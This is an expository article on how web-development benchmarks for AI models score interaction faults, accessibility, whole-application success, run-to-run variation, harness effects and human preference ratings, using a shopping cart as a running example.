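Some parts of visual quality don't depend much on taste. People largely agree on whether text is legible, and it's a matter of fact whether one button has different corners from the rest. Benchmarks could score these separately from attractiveness, so that a high score for attractiveness doesn't make up for illegible text in an average.

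Originality is harder to score because one page isn't enough to judge it. A model that gives every shop the same purple gradient and three rounded cards may get a good score each time, since each page looks tidy on its own. To detect the repetition, a benchmark would have to compare the model's pages for different requests. It could also give models both the vague requests and their expanded versions, and have people rank the results for each. If the two rankings differed, the detailed specifications would be hiding differences in how well models design.

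## Which interaction faults do the scores miss?

One click is enough to show that a shopping cart's "Add one" button does nothing. Other faults appear only after a certain sequence of actions, a reload, two quick clicks or a press of the Tab key, and fewer graders look for those:

| What reveals the fault | Example in the cart | A grader that would notice | A grader that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
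| One click | "Add one" does nothing | The Playwright test shown earlier | A judge that sees only the first screenshot |
| A sequence of steps | Adding a mug cancels a discount entered earlier | EvoWeb's integration tests | The Playwright test, which clicks once |
| A reload | The mugs disappear | Vision2Web's evaluator | Any grader that never reloads the page |
| Exact timing | Two quick clicks add only one mug | A script that clicks twice without waiting | An agent that thinks between clicks |
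| Another means of input | The Tab key skips the button | A script that uses only the keyboard | EvoWeb's agent, whose tests leave out the keyboard |

Faults further down the table can be just as serious. A customer who loses a full cart by reloading the page may be more annoyed than one who finds a button that doesn't work.

### Replaying a recorded session

For *IWR-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded people using 100 real websites and asked models to rebuild the pages from the videos. The 113 tasks average 35 seconds of video and 8.9 actions each. The model also receives the site's pictures and icons, under meaningless file names, and returns a single HTML file. It gets no description of how the page should behave, so it has to work out from the video that, for example, a menu sorts the products by price.

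A browser agent then carries out the recorded actions on the new page. An action fails if the agent can't perform it or if a required result doesn't appear. Gemini 2.5 Pro compares screenshots from before and after the action to judge whether the result appeared. The functional score is the share of actions that succeed. The visual score compares the page with the original, but only at selected points that the agent reached.

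GPT-5 had the best result in 2025, with a functional score of 24.39% and a visual score of 64.25%. A broken page can keep a high visual score, so the gap is weaker evidence than it seems that models copy appearance better than behaviour. Suppose the recording for the cart has four actions: open the page, add a mug, enter a discount code and check out. If only the first works, the functional score is 25%, but the visual score depends only on the opening view and could be 90%.

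The functional score can also be lenient, because only 403 of the 1,001 actions come with a check of the result. For the others, the agent only has to perform the action, so a click on a dead button can count as a success. That makes 24.39% look even worse, although one failure can cause several others. For example, if a menu never opens, the agent can't click anything inside it.

Chen and colleagues also break down a combined score, weighted 70% on function and 30% on appearance, by type of interaction. GPT-5 scored 61.85 on pages that only need scrolling, 35.43 on pages with simple controls such as filters and tabs, 35.12 on multi-step workflows, and 25.26 on games and other pages that follow an algorithm. Most of the drop is between scrolling pages and pages with simple controls, while multi-step workflows score almost the same as simple controls. The scrolling and algorithmic scores are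 imprecise because they cover only 9 and 12 tasks. For 2048, a game in which the player slides numbered tiles together, Grok-4 inferred the rules from the video, but in Qwen2.5-VL-72B's version the tiles didn't merge when the up arrow was pressed.

Newer models do much better. In *Rendering-in-the-Loop*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a functional score of 50.12 and a visual score of 68.88 for GPT-5.5. The functional score had doubled, while the visual score had risen by less than five points. Xiao, Dai and colleagues reported a functional score of 80.00 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The two papers evidently used different set-ups, because Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.28 in the first and 20.62 in the second. Since Qwen scored lower in the second paper, lenient grading probably doesn't explain Luna's 80.00.

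Guo and colleagues were mainly testing a repair system called RILA. It replays the recorded actions in a browser, stops at the first one that fails, and gives the screenshots and log to a model that suggests fixes. A second model edits the code, and the cycle runs three times. Stopping is realistic, since a customer who can't open the cart can't check out either, but it hides later faults. If the second of ten actions fails, RILA's internal interaction score is 1/10 whether or not the other eight would have worked, and the reviewing model learns nothing about them until the next round. (The published scores come from IWR-Bench's evaluation method instead.)

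RILA raised Qwen3.5-9B's functional score from 34.28 to 46.90, but little of this gain came from running the page. In the simplest version, the much larger Kimi K2.6 criticised the page without browser feedback and Qwen rewrote it, which still raised the score to 42.47. Adding browser feedback improved the functional score by only about half a point, but the appearance score by almost four. RILA's practice actions are also the same ones the benchmark later scores, so scores without RILA are a better guide to what a model can do alone.

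### Faults that need several steps

WebRISE, a benchmark from June 2026, tests sequences explicitly. According to *JoyFrontBench*, WebRISE maps each requirement to page states, transitions between them and assertions, and counts the requirement as met only if every check passes. Its score is the share of requirements met. For the cart, one requirement might be that a discount still applies after the quantity changes. The states could be one mug, one mug with the discount, and two mugs with the discount, and the test could check the total at each. A grader that tested the discount and the "Add one" button separately, each on a fresh page, would pass a cart that loses the discount when the quantity changes.

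LiveEvalBench comes close to this separate testing because Wang and colleagues instruct the agent to make every check independent and start it from a clean state. A check can still include several steps, but it will catch the lost discount only if the agent that plans the checks includes that combination.

*WebUIProof* (October 2026) instead uses many small tests, about 3,000 for 219 tasks. Of these tasks, 149 are general pages, such as dashboards and games, and 70 are 3D simulations. An agent explored an example of each page, listed its elements and wrote tests for them, then added tests for any element that had none. The tests cover 97.23% of the required elements, but an element counts as covered if any test uses or checks it. A shopping cart could therefore reach 100% without any test of two controls together. A task has about 14 tests on average, while a page with ten controls has 90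 ordered pairs of controls.

Another agent then runs these tests on the models' pages. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had the best overall results, at 46.10% for general pages and 40.24% for simulations, with half credit for partial passes. The similar totals hide quite different problems:

| Claude Sonnet 4's outcomes | General pages | 3D simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Page didn't build | 30% | 0% |
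| Page ran, test failed | 13% | 50% |
| Page ran, test partly passed | 22% | 20% |
| Page ran, test passed | 35% | 30% |

About 18% of the tests failed outright on the general pages that ran. The simulations all ran, but half of their tests failed. Some of these failures may be the agent's mistakes, because it finds its targets through the DOM, and the objects in a 3D scene normally exist only as pixels on a canvas. The agent's verdicts matched those of human testers in 82% to 86% of the cases *WebUIProof* compared, but all of those cases were general pages.

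The agent's step limit also affects how often it agrees with people, which rose from 80.0% with five steps to 86.7% with fifteen. A limit that is too low penalises pages that need a long sequence of steps to test.

Even a test that performs the right steps can miss a fault if it checks only part of the page afterwards. One of *JoyFrontBench*'s tasks is a personal finance dashboard, where a transfer should change the balance, the transaction list, the charts and the budgets. In 13 of 15 runs, some of these views didn't update. The balance and the list could be right while a budget stayed unchanged, so a test that read only the balance would pass.

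In another task, fields inherit their values from a template. When a user resets a field, it should return to the template's value and update when the template changes. This also failed in 13 of 15 runs. The field can show the right value after the reset, so a user might not notice the fault until the template changes and the field keeps its old value.

### Is responding to a click a strength or a weakness?

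Wang and colleagues found that models lose the most points on interaction with the running page. In *JoyFrontBench*, however, models score highest on response to direct actions, averaging 95.31%, the best result among eight abilities. The two studies use different definitions, scoring rules and working conditions, so these results need not conflict.

*JoyFrontBench* defines interaction narrowly, as whether a click, drag, scroll or key press produces the expected response. It counts whether the page stays consistent over several steps or after a reload as state management (average 90.08%), and whether a new input correctly updates the total as computational rendering (average 90.13%). LiveEvalBench's interaction criterion is broader and also covers whether the page gives clear feedback and is intuitive to use.

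LiveEvalBench is also stricter, because code that fails a single check loses all the points for that criterion. Code of the same quality could therefore get an almost perfect score on one benchmark and a mediocre score on the other.

The models' working conditions may matter even more. In LiveEvalBench, models write the whole project in a single reply, while JoyFrontBench gives its models a harness and up to five hours, so they can run the page, notice a button that doesn't work and fix it before submitting.

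LiveEvalBench's result is partly due to its scoring, which gives interaction and appearance more points than the other criteria. The browser judge also agreed with people less often on interaction (83.0% of the time) than on appearance (88.7%). Together, the results suggest that simple controls usually work when a model has been able to test them, and that keeping several parts of a page consistent is harder.

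### Games, animation and quick clicks

Suppose the vanilla cart saves each change to a server before updating the page:

```js
document.querySelector("#add").addEventListener("click", async () => {
  const next = qty + 1;
  await saveToServer(next);  // takes half a second
  qty = next;
  document.querySelector("#qty").textContent = qty;
  document.querySelector("#total").textContent = qty * 8;
});
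```

If a customer with one mug in the cart clicks twice within half a second, both clicks add one to the original count, and the cart ends up with two mugs instead of three. An agent that takes a screenshot and spends five seconds processing it before clicking again will never trigger this fault. A script that checks for $16 after the first click can also miss it, because Playwright waits until the total changes, and by then the second click works normally. To find the fault, the script has to click twice with no check in between and then look for $24.

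Games are even harder for an agent that pauses between actions. While the agent thinks for five seconds, a game running at 60 frames per second draws 300 new frames, so the obstacle in the agent's screenshot has already reached the player. The agent then sees "Game over" and can't tell whether the game is broken or its own reaction was too slow.

The agent may miss an animation. A menu that slides open in 0.3 seconds looks the same in before-and-after screenshots as one that appears instantly. Lei and colleagues admit that WebCompass's judge handles games and animation poorly.

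Models tested on IWR-Bench can similarly miss short animations in their input. Those that can't process video directly receive one frame per second, so a 0.3-second animation falls between two frames about 70% of the time. The evaluator also compares screenshots only after the page has settled, so leaving the animation out doesn't lower a model's visual score.

Yang and colleagues designed the judge for Cookie-Bench (May 2026) with these problems in mind. The benchmark has 1,000 requests for static pages and interactive applications. Its software freezes the page between each screenshot and the agent's next action. The agent moves the mouse gradually and types at a natural speed, because some controls behave differently when a program operates them instantly. A model can judge the timing afterwards from the recorded video and sound.

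Freezing the page gives the agent a fair chance at a game but also unlimited time to react, so a game much too fast for people could seem playable. A benchmark could reduce this problem by letting the game run for another quarter of a second, roughly a human reaction time, before each action.

Yang and colleagues tested the judge against people on 528 pages, using pairs of pages built for the same request. When the judge had only the code and one screenshot, it agreed with people about which page worked better, or that they were equal, in 32.1% of pairs. Agreement rose to 52.9% with the full procedure, which adds both video and use of the page, so the comparison doesn't show how much the video contributed. Agreement of 52.9% is rather low for a judge with this much evidence.

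A judge can also detect a fault but deduct too little for it. In the Super Mario game where the jump was too short, the judge lowered the functionality score only from 8 to 7 out of 10, even though a player would presumably never see the rest of the level.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first among the 13 models on Cookie-Bench, with 83.3 points in React and 84.2 in plain HTML. Graphics and animation were a weakness for all of them. Projects that don't build never reach the later stages of the evaluation, which could inflate the score of a model that fails mostly on hard tasks. If a model averaged 80 points with 5% of its projects left out, counting those as zero would lower the average to 76. In React, the difference is unlikely to be larger than that, because at least 94.9% of each model's projects ran. Also, 79% of React failures came from problems in the evaluation software, and it would be unfair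 to give the models zero for those.

Direct measurement can settle some questions about timing better than a video. In one *JoyFrontBench* task, an animated octopus plays a jazz drum kit, and each drum or cymbal should move when a stick hits it. The evaluator measured the struck drums and cymbals at nine moments and got identical values each time, so they never moved. The kick drum's beater did move in the same data, which confirmed that the method could detect movement. Direct measurement works well when the request specifies what should move and when, but it can't establish whether an animation feels smooth.

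### Keyboards and screen readers

Many people use web pages without a mouse. Some press Tab to move from one control to the next and Enter to activate it. Blind users often rely on a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. A model could easily write a cart that excludes both groups:

```html
<div id="add" class="button">Add one</div>
```

With some CSS and a click handler, this `div` looks and works like a button for mouse users. But Tab skips it, so keyboard users can't activate it, and a screen reader may read "Add one" without saying that it's a button. A `<button>` element avoids both problems by default.

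The Playwright test shown earlier would catch the fault by accident, because it looks for an element with the role of a button. A test that found the element by its id would pass. A model could also pass the role-based test by adding `role="button"` to the `div`. A screen reader would then announce the `div` as a button, but users still couldn't reach it with Tab.

Agents that work mainly with a mouse are also unlikely to notice when a page can't be used with a keyboard alone. *WebUIProof*'s agent can click, type, select, scroll, drag, hover and wait, but it has no separate action for pressing Tab. *JoyFrontBench* includes keyboard input among its direct actions, and HTMLBench's tests press keys. Such tests can check a game's arrow-key controls, but the game can pass even if a player needs a mouse to start it.

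WebCoderBench has a separate accessibility score, but none of the other benchmarks discussed in this section publishes one. Yang and colleagues describe WebCoderBench's accessibility checks as static, meaning they don't involve using the page. WebCompass's repair results provide some indirect evidence about accessibility, because models were poor at restoring correct headings and image descriptions, which screen readers depend on. But the benchmark inserted those faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often models make the same mistakes in new pages.

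Automated checkers are good at finding missing code but can't judge whether the code that is there helps anyone:

| A program can check that | It can't easily tell whether |
|---|---|
| The picture of the mug has a description | The description matches the picture |
| The discount field has a label | The label makes sense to a customer |
| Tab reaches every standard button | The order of the buttons suits the task |
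| The new total is in the DOM | A screen reader user learns that it has changed |

The last row is easy to overlook. When a sighted customer presses "Add one", the total visibly changes from $8 to $16. A screen reader may stay silent, because the user's focus is still on the button. The developer can mark the total as something to announce:

```html
<p role="status">Total: $<span id="total">8</span></p>
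```

A general checker doesn't require this, since nothing in it specifies which text on the page matters to a customer. Focus, meaning the control that receives key presses, is hard to check for a similar reason. If the cart opens a window to confirm the order, focus should move into that window and return to the cart when the window closes. A script can test this, but only if its writer knows that the window exists and what opens it.

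Yang and colleagues warn that automated evaluators may reward visual polish at the expense of accessibility. An agent could counteract this by using the page as a disabled customer would. Wang and colleagues suggest extending LiveEvalBench with an evaluator that represents a visually impaired user and relies on the accessibility tree, the version of the page that browsers provide to screen readers. They report no results for this extension. If such an agent tried to buy two mugs with only that tree and a keyboard, it would get stuck at the `div` that looks like a button.

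## Does a high score mean that the whole application works?

Suppose an online shop has eight essential functions, such as adding a mug to the cart, changing the quantity and paying. If each function works 95% of the time, a benchmark that averages over functions gives the model a score of 95%. But if the failures are independent, all eight functions work in only about 66% (0.95⁸) of the shops the model builds.

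Real failures are seldom fully independent. If one broken file always broke all eight functions, 95% of the shops would be flawless, but only 60% would be if no shop ever had two faults. The average score would be the same in both cases, so a benchmark has to count the working applications separately. WebCompass's harmonic mean lowers the score of a page with a broken feature, but it doesn't count the pages on which everything essential works.

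### Deciding in advance what is essential

*JoyFrontBench*, which researchers at the Chinese online retailer JD.com published in November 2026, makes such a count. They asked more than 30 of the company's engineers and data analysts what front ends they needed, and turned the answers into 100 problems. A language model removed confidential details and any dependence on the company's servers, and human reviewers checked that each specification was clear. The problems contain 764 tasks with 2,596 criteria. Seventy problems form the test set, and the researchers published the other 30 and used them to settle the scoring rules before running the test.

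They also marked some criteria as mandatory before any model saw the problems. A mandatory criterion checks that a necessary step works or that it leaves the right result behind, such as the correct balance after a transfer. Any task with a mandatory criterion is a core task. For each core task, *A* is the share of its criteria that the application meets, and each *y* is 1 if the application meets a particular mandatory criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance rule is then

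*P* = 1 if *A* ≥ 0.8 and *y*₁ × *y*₂ × … × *y*ₘ = 1, otherwise *P* = 0

*S* = *B* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ

where *B* is 1 if the application builds and runs. In words, a core task passes if the application meets all of its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall. The application succeeds if it runs and every core task passes in the same run. A model can't combine a good checkout from one attempt with a good cart from another.

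Suppose the checkout task has five criteria, two of them mandatory. An application that misses one criterion has an *A* of 0.8, whichever criterion it is. It still passes if that criterion is optional, but if it is mandatory, the task fails and so does the whole application. Visual comparisons with a reference page affect the average task score but can't make an application fail.

These are the test-set results in percent, with OpenHands as the harness:

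| Model | Average task score | Core tasks passed | Applications that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 89.56 | 83.02 | 57.62 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.98 | 82.62 | 56.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.53 | 82.34 | 55.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.77 | 80.16 | 47.62 |
| GLM-5.3 | 83.63 | 72.82 | 40.00 |
| Average | 87.69 | 80.19 | 51.52 |

The average task score was therefore almost 88%, but the success rate was only about one in two. Independent failures would produce a gap close to this. If an application had three core tasks and each independently passed 80.19% of the time, all three would pass 51.6% of the time. The two applications that the paper describes in detail have three and four core tasks, so failures in this benchmark may cluster only slightly.

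On the public problems, 32.3% of the failed applications had an average task score of at least 90%. One of them, a version of the personal finance dashboard, scored 90.48%. When the judge entered −5 as the amount of a transfer, the page should have rejected it, but it silently dropped the minus sign and asked the user to confirm a transfer of $5.00. A valid transfer also failed to update the budgets. Five of the seven tasks earned full marks and the other two earned 66.67% each. But the application had missed a mandatory criterion in each of those two tasks, so only two of its four core tasks passed.

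### How strict should the rule be?

The animated octopus drummer is a more debatable failure, because someone who wanted an amusing animation might well accept it. It met all six mandatory criteria and scored 87.50%, but the octopus's arms didn't taper and the drums didn't move when the sticks hit them. These faults put two of its three core tasks below the threshold, at 75% and 50%.

Of the failed runs on the public problems for which the judge's verdicts were valid, 28.6% had met every mandatory criterion. If the rule had ignored the 80% threshold, these runs would have succeeded too, and the success rate on the public problems would have been about 65% instead of 51%. The researchers also tried other thresholds on these problems:

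| Share of its criteria that a core task must meet | Applications that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 75% | 58.22% |
| 80% | 50.89% |
| 90% | 44.89% |

The rate moves this much because most core tasks have few criteria. An application that misses one criterion out of four meets 75%, so it passes at the lowest threshold and fails at the next. For 86.6% of the core tasks, an application must meet every criterion to reach the 80% threshold. The researchers chose that threshold before running the test set, so they didn't tune it to those results. The figure of 51.52% still depends on their choice, and on a judge that disagreed with people on about one criterion in six.

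A list of essential functions is still useful, because counting every fault can be misleading. *VISTA* (2026) reports an audit of web applications built by 12 systems, in which 90.1% of the scored applications had at least one control that showed no response to an automatic probe. This doesn't mean that those applications were useless, because the control might have been a minor link in the footer, or the probe might have missed a subtle response.

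*ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only applications that are fully correct on the first try. Its tasks come from records of real use and cover 15 applications. Claude Opus 4.6 got 46% fully right and GPT-5.2 got 42%, while no model with public weights exceeded 12%. Adding a feature to a stable reference project was easier than building from scratch, but seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own code.

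### Vibe Code Bench and the 90% rule

*Vibe Code Bench*, from the evaluation company Vals AI, tests models on building applications that need more than a front end. It has 100 short descriptions of applications to build, including personal tools, products for new businesses and internal company software. Of these applications, 28 need to send email, take payments or both. Half of the descriptions are public, and the official scores come from the other half. A model has up to five hours to build each application in OpenHands. It must use React and a ready-made database service, because applications built with many different tools were too hard to evaluate consistently.

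A browser agent then tests 964 workflows, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. The workflows contain 10,131 steps, an average of about 10.5 each. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over its applications.

In the March 2026 paper, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, explains that Vals AI based this threshold on how often human testers agreed. The threshold gives some protection against grading errors, but it doesn't account for which step failed. A ten-step workflow would pass even if the customer couldn't pay, as long as the other nine steps succeeded.

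GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the 16 models in March, with 61.8%. (The conference's one-line summary of *Vibe Code Bench* gives 58%, but the abstract on the same page gives 61.8%.) Payments and email made the tasks much harder. It scored 71.3% on applications that needed neither and 29.6% on the seven that needed both.

The five best models passed an average of about 56% of workflows, but only 8.8% of their applications passed every workflow, and 12.8% passed none. If workflows had failed independently, fewer than 1% of applications would have passed them all. Failures in this benchmark therefore cluster heavily, unlike those in JoyFrontBench. One reason may be that most of the applications start with a sign-up page, and if nobody can sign up, every workflow that needs an account fails. Problems with accounts and access caused 20.4% of the failed workflows in applications that started successfully.

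Scores have since risen a lot, under a stricter rule. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a workflow has passed only if every step succeeds since 23 November 2026. A second model now reviews each failed check against the screenshots and other evidence. The stricter rule makes such a review more important, because one wrongly failed step is enough to fail a working feature. In March, the grading agent had agreed with human testers on only 86.4% of steps. (GPT-5.2, which Vals AI also tried as a grader, agreed with them on 36.1%.)

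Vals AI applied the new rule to applications that the models had already built, and all scores fell. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026 with 83.52%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.23%. The top score was still 22 points higher than in March, and the real improvement is probably larger because the new rule is harder.

The new score is still an average over workflows. A score of 83.52% could mean that five out of six applications were flawless and the rest didn't work at all, or that nearly every application had one or two broken workflows. The March results suggest something in between, and Vals AI notes that no model consistently builds applications that pass every test.

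### Do models that test their own work do better?

In the March results, models that opened their own applications in a browser more often tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the score had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of browser actions per application, but only 0.09 with the number of file edits. GPT-5.2 used the browser 26.4 times per application, scored 53.5% and built six flawless applications. The related GPT-5.2-Codex used it 9.4 times per application, scored 37.9% and built one flawless application.

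Testing plausibly helps, because a model that tries its own sign-up page can fix a fault there before it ruins every workflow. But the evidence is only a correlation. Better models may be better at both building and testing, and with 16 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.90. Reasoning effort may also explain some of the difference between the two GPT models, because GPT-5.2 ran at a higher setting and GPT's scores rose with reasoning effort in a separate test on 20 applications.

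All the models had instructions to test their applications before submitting them, so few browser actions may partly reflect a failure to follow instructions. A direct experiment would have the same model build the same applications with and without a browser.

### The same request on another day

The JoyFrontBench researchers had every model build each test application three times in OpenHands. This table shows how often the three attempts succeeded, in percent of the 70 problems:

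| Model | All three succeeded | One or two succeeded | None succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 38.6 | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.0 | 65.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 37.1 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.4 | 51.4 | 27.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 34.3 |
| Average | 26.9 | 48.6 | 24.6 |

On average, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on almost half of the problems. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same overall success rate, but GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time on 28 problems and Kimi K3 on only 14. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on more problems, 60 compared with 54. Someone who can check the result and try again might prefer Kimi K3, while someone who can't would be better off with GPT-5.6 Sol.

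Pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, while pass@*k* requires only one of them to succeed. If *c* out of *m* attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate of pass^*k* for that task is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*). With three attempts and *k* = 3, this is 1 if all three succeeded and 0 otherwise. The five models in the table average 26.9% on pass^3, 51.5% on single-run success and 75.4% on pass@3.

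Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of variation on 500 general programming tasks. They ran each set-up ten times, and the gap between its lowest and highest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, didn't remove the variation. Two attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then developed into different solutions. Other things being equal, scores on a test with 70 problems would vary about 2.7 times as much as scores on one with 500.

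Some of the variation in JoyFrontBench may come from the judge, which graded each attempt afresh. *Vibe Code Bench* separates variation in the grading from variation in the builds on a small scale. Three models built the same six applications five times each, and the browser agent also graded one fixed set of applications from each model five times. Differences between the builds accounted for 74% to 93% of the variation, depending on the model. A single set can score well above a model's average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixed set averaged 37.6% over the five gradings, while its five new sets averaged 19.4%.

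When Lei and colleagues counted only the worst of four attempts at each WebCompass task, Gemini 3 Pro's overall score fell from 66.96 to 53.56, and Qwen3-VL-235B's fell from 39.95 to 27.78. They conclude that Gemini is more consistent, because it kept 80% of its score and Qwen kept 70%. But Gemini lost slightly more points (13.4 against 12.2), so the conclusion depends on measuring the loss as a percentage.

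They also justify the measure by pointing out that users typically rely on a single attempt. But the ordinary score already measures how well a single attempt does on average, and the worst of four understates it. Worst-of-four is more relevant to a company that builds many sites and can't check them all.

### The same model in another harness

The researchers at JD.com also ran the five models in OpenCode, another open-source harness, with the same problems and the same time limit:

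| Model | Success in OpenHands | Success in OpenCode | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 57.62% | 56.67% | +0.95 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.67% | 45.71% | +10.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.71% | 46.67% | +9.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.62% | 35.71% | +11.90 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.00% | 49.05% | −9.05 |

GLM-5.3 came last in OpenHands and second in OpenCode. Chance could explain part of this. If OpenCode runs vary about as much as the three OpenHands runs did, each difference between the harnesses probably has a standard error of 3 to 5 points. Differences of 9 to 12 points are two to three times that, so most of them probably reflect a real effect of the harness.

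The two harnesses manage a model's work differently, including what it can still see of its earlier steps and when it stops. On the public problems, runs in OpenHands averaged 59 minutes and 9.5 million tokens, compared with 40 minutes and 6.2 million in OpenCode. Extra time for testing and repair might explain why four of the models did better in OpenHands, but not why GLM-5.3 did worse.

Other studies also find that a score depends on both the model and the harness. Nukrai and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the original WebGen-Bench requests, and it did substantially better in a harness that let it run and revise its code than in WebGen-Bench's own two-stage set-up. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the choice of harness changed pass rates by at most 8 points for two recent models, but changed token use by a factor of up to 40. *Identical Runs, Different Results*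 (2026) found that the ranking of coding agents on a single task reversed when the underlying model changed.

### What is a small lead worth?

Qwen3.8 Max ranks first on JoyFrontBench with 121 successful runs out of 210, followed by Kimi K3 with 119 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 117. The difference between first and third is 1.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points from run-to-run variation alone, so these results can't establish which of the three is best. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks third by successful runs but had the highest average task score.

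Vibe Code Bench's official test has 50 applications, and the leading models' March scores had standard errors of 4 to 5 points. GPT-5.3-Codex's 4.2-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore weak evidence that it was better. Comparing two models application by application is more precise, but if the differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, their average would still have a standard error of 2.8 points. Claude Fable 5.2's December lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 was smaller than that, at 2.6 points.

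Reliably detecting small differences takes many more runs than most benchmarks use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimates that telling similar agents apart on its single task would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent. That range doesn't apply to benchmarks with many tasks, but for any comparison, Bjarnason and colleagues recommend deciding how large a difference matters and then calculating how many runs it takes to detect it.

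Large gaps are much safer to rely on. On the December leaderboard, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 19.42%, too far behind Claude Fable 5.2 for luck to plausibly explain the difference. The leading models often differ more clearly in cost than in score. GPT-6.2 Sol was four points behind Claude Fable 5.2 but cost $3.23 per application instead of $22.13. For the price of one attempt with Fable, a developer could have Sol build the same application six times and keep the version that works best.

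## Do the scores predict how useful a model is to developers?

A model can be useful to developers in at least four ways. People may prefer the pages it makes, a project's maintainers may accept its code, the work may take less time, and the code may be easy to change later. These don't always go together. For example, people may prefer a good-looking shopping cart even if its code is too muddled for any colleague to accept. There is plenty of evidence about preference but much less about the other three.

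### How paired votes become ratings

Arena runs a public leaderboard for web development with more than 120 entries. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models each build a website, and the visitor votes for the better one. According to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, visitors see even the pages that contain errors, so a model can lose a vote because its page is broken.

The votes become ratings through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength *s* and assumes that

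P(A beats B) = *s*A / (*s*A + *s*B)

If A wins three of its four votes against B, the best estimate is that A is three times as strong. If B also wins three of four against C, the formula predicts that A would win nine out of ten against C, even if nobody has ever compared the two. The rating is 400 × log₁₀(*s*), usually with a constant added, so a threefold difference in strength is worth 191 points. In terms of the ratings *R*,

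P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

A 5-point lead means winning about 51% of the votes, and a 165-point lead means winning 72%. The formula gives each model a single rating, which averages over all visitors and requests. A model that builds excellent games and poor dashboards may get the same rating as one that is decent at both.

Design Arena, a separate site, gets more votes from each request. According to DesignArena's *Methodology*, four anonymous models answer the same request, and the visitor ranks them through five paired votes. All votes count equally, but each page appears in two or three of the five, so a visitor who dislikes one page for an odd reason affects the ratings more than once. Five votes from one person are therefore weaker evidence than five votes from different people. Sacra, an investment research firm, points out in *Design Arena conflict of interest*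 that the site's main paying customers are the companies whose models it ranks. This isn't evidence of bias, but it gives readers a reason to want the site's rules and data made public.

Both sites let the general public vote, but the freelance marketplace Contra used professionals. For Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), 68 designers cast 4,311 blind votes on designs for 33 briefs from real clients. They also judged a human-made design for each brief under the same conditions as the models' designs.

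The table shows the models that appear on both boards in November 2026. The Arena ratings are for 16 to 22 November and come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

| Entry | Arena rating, web development | Contra rating | Contra comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt | – | 1931 | 90% |
| Human-made designs | – | 1739 | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1824 ± 16 | 1713 | 73% |
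| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1819 ± 11 | 1691 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1772 ± 9 | 1667 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1769 ± 15 | 1366 | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1764 ± 8 | 1638 | 66% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1743 ± 9 | 1668 | 70% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1683 ± 9 | 1663 | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1670 ± 12 | 1434 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 1659 ± 6 | 1415 | 40% |

Four newer models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6.2 Sol and Qwen4 Max) entered Arena's top ten that week with ratings between 1751 and 1766. Contra lists Gestalt only as "stealth" and does not name its maker.

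The human-made designs scored higher than every named model, but their lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is too small to be conclusive. Contra Labs gives 95% intervals of 71% to 78% for the human designs and 69% to 76% for Fable. These intervals are probably too narrow. They are almost exactly as wide as they would be if the roughly 507 comparisons for each entry were independent, but those comparisons all use the same 33 briefs. If the human designers' success rate varied between briefs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the choice of briefs alone would add an uncertainty of about 7 points in either direction.

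The two groups of voters disagree sharply about Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena's visitors put it fourth, with a rating that implies it would beat Kimi K3.1 Pro 62% of the time. Among Contra's designers, Carbon won 36% of its comparisons and Kimi 71%. One way to measure the overall agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. For the nine models on both boards ρ is 0.65, and without Carbon it would be 0.88. So even human preference rankings depend on who is judging and whether they are judging a quick request of their own or a client's brief.

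### What the voters don't see

Blind voting hides the models' names, which removes one source of bias, but voters still miss much of what matters to a developer. A visitor who asked for an online shop probably presses a few buttons and picks a favourite. Few will reload the page to check that the cart kept its items, try the shop on a phone, or navigate it with the Tab key. Even fewer are likely to read the code, which no voter has to maintain.

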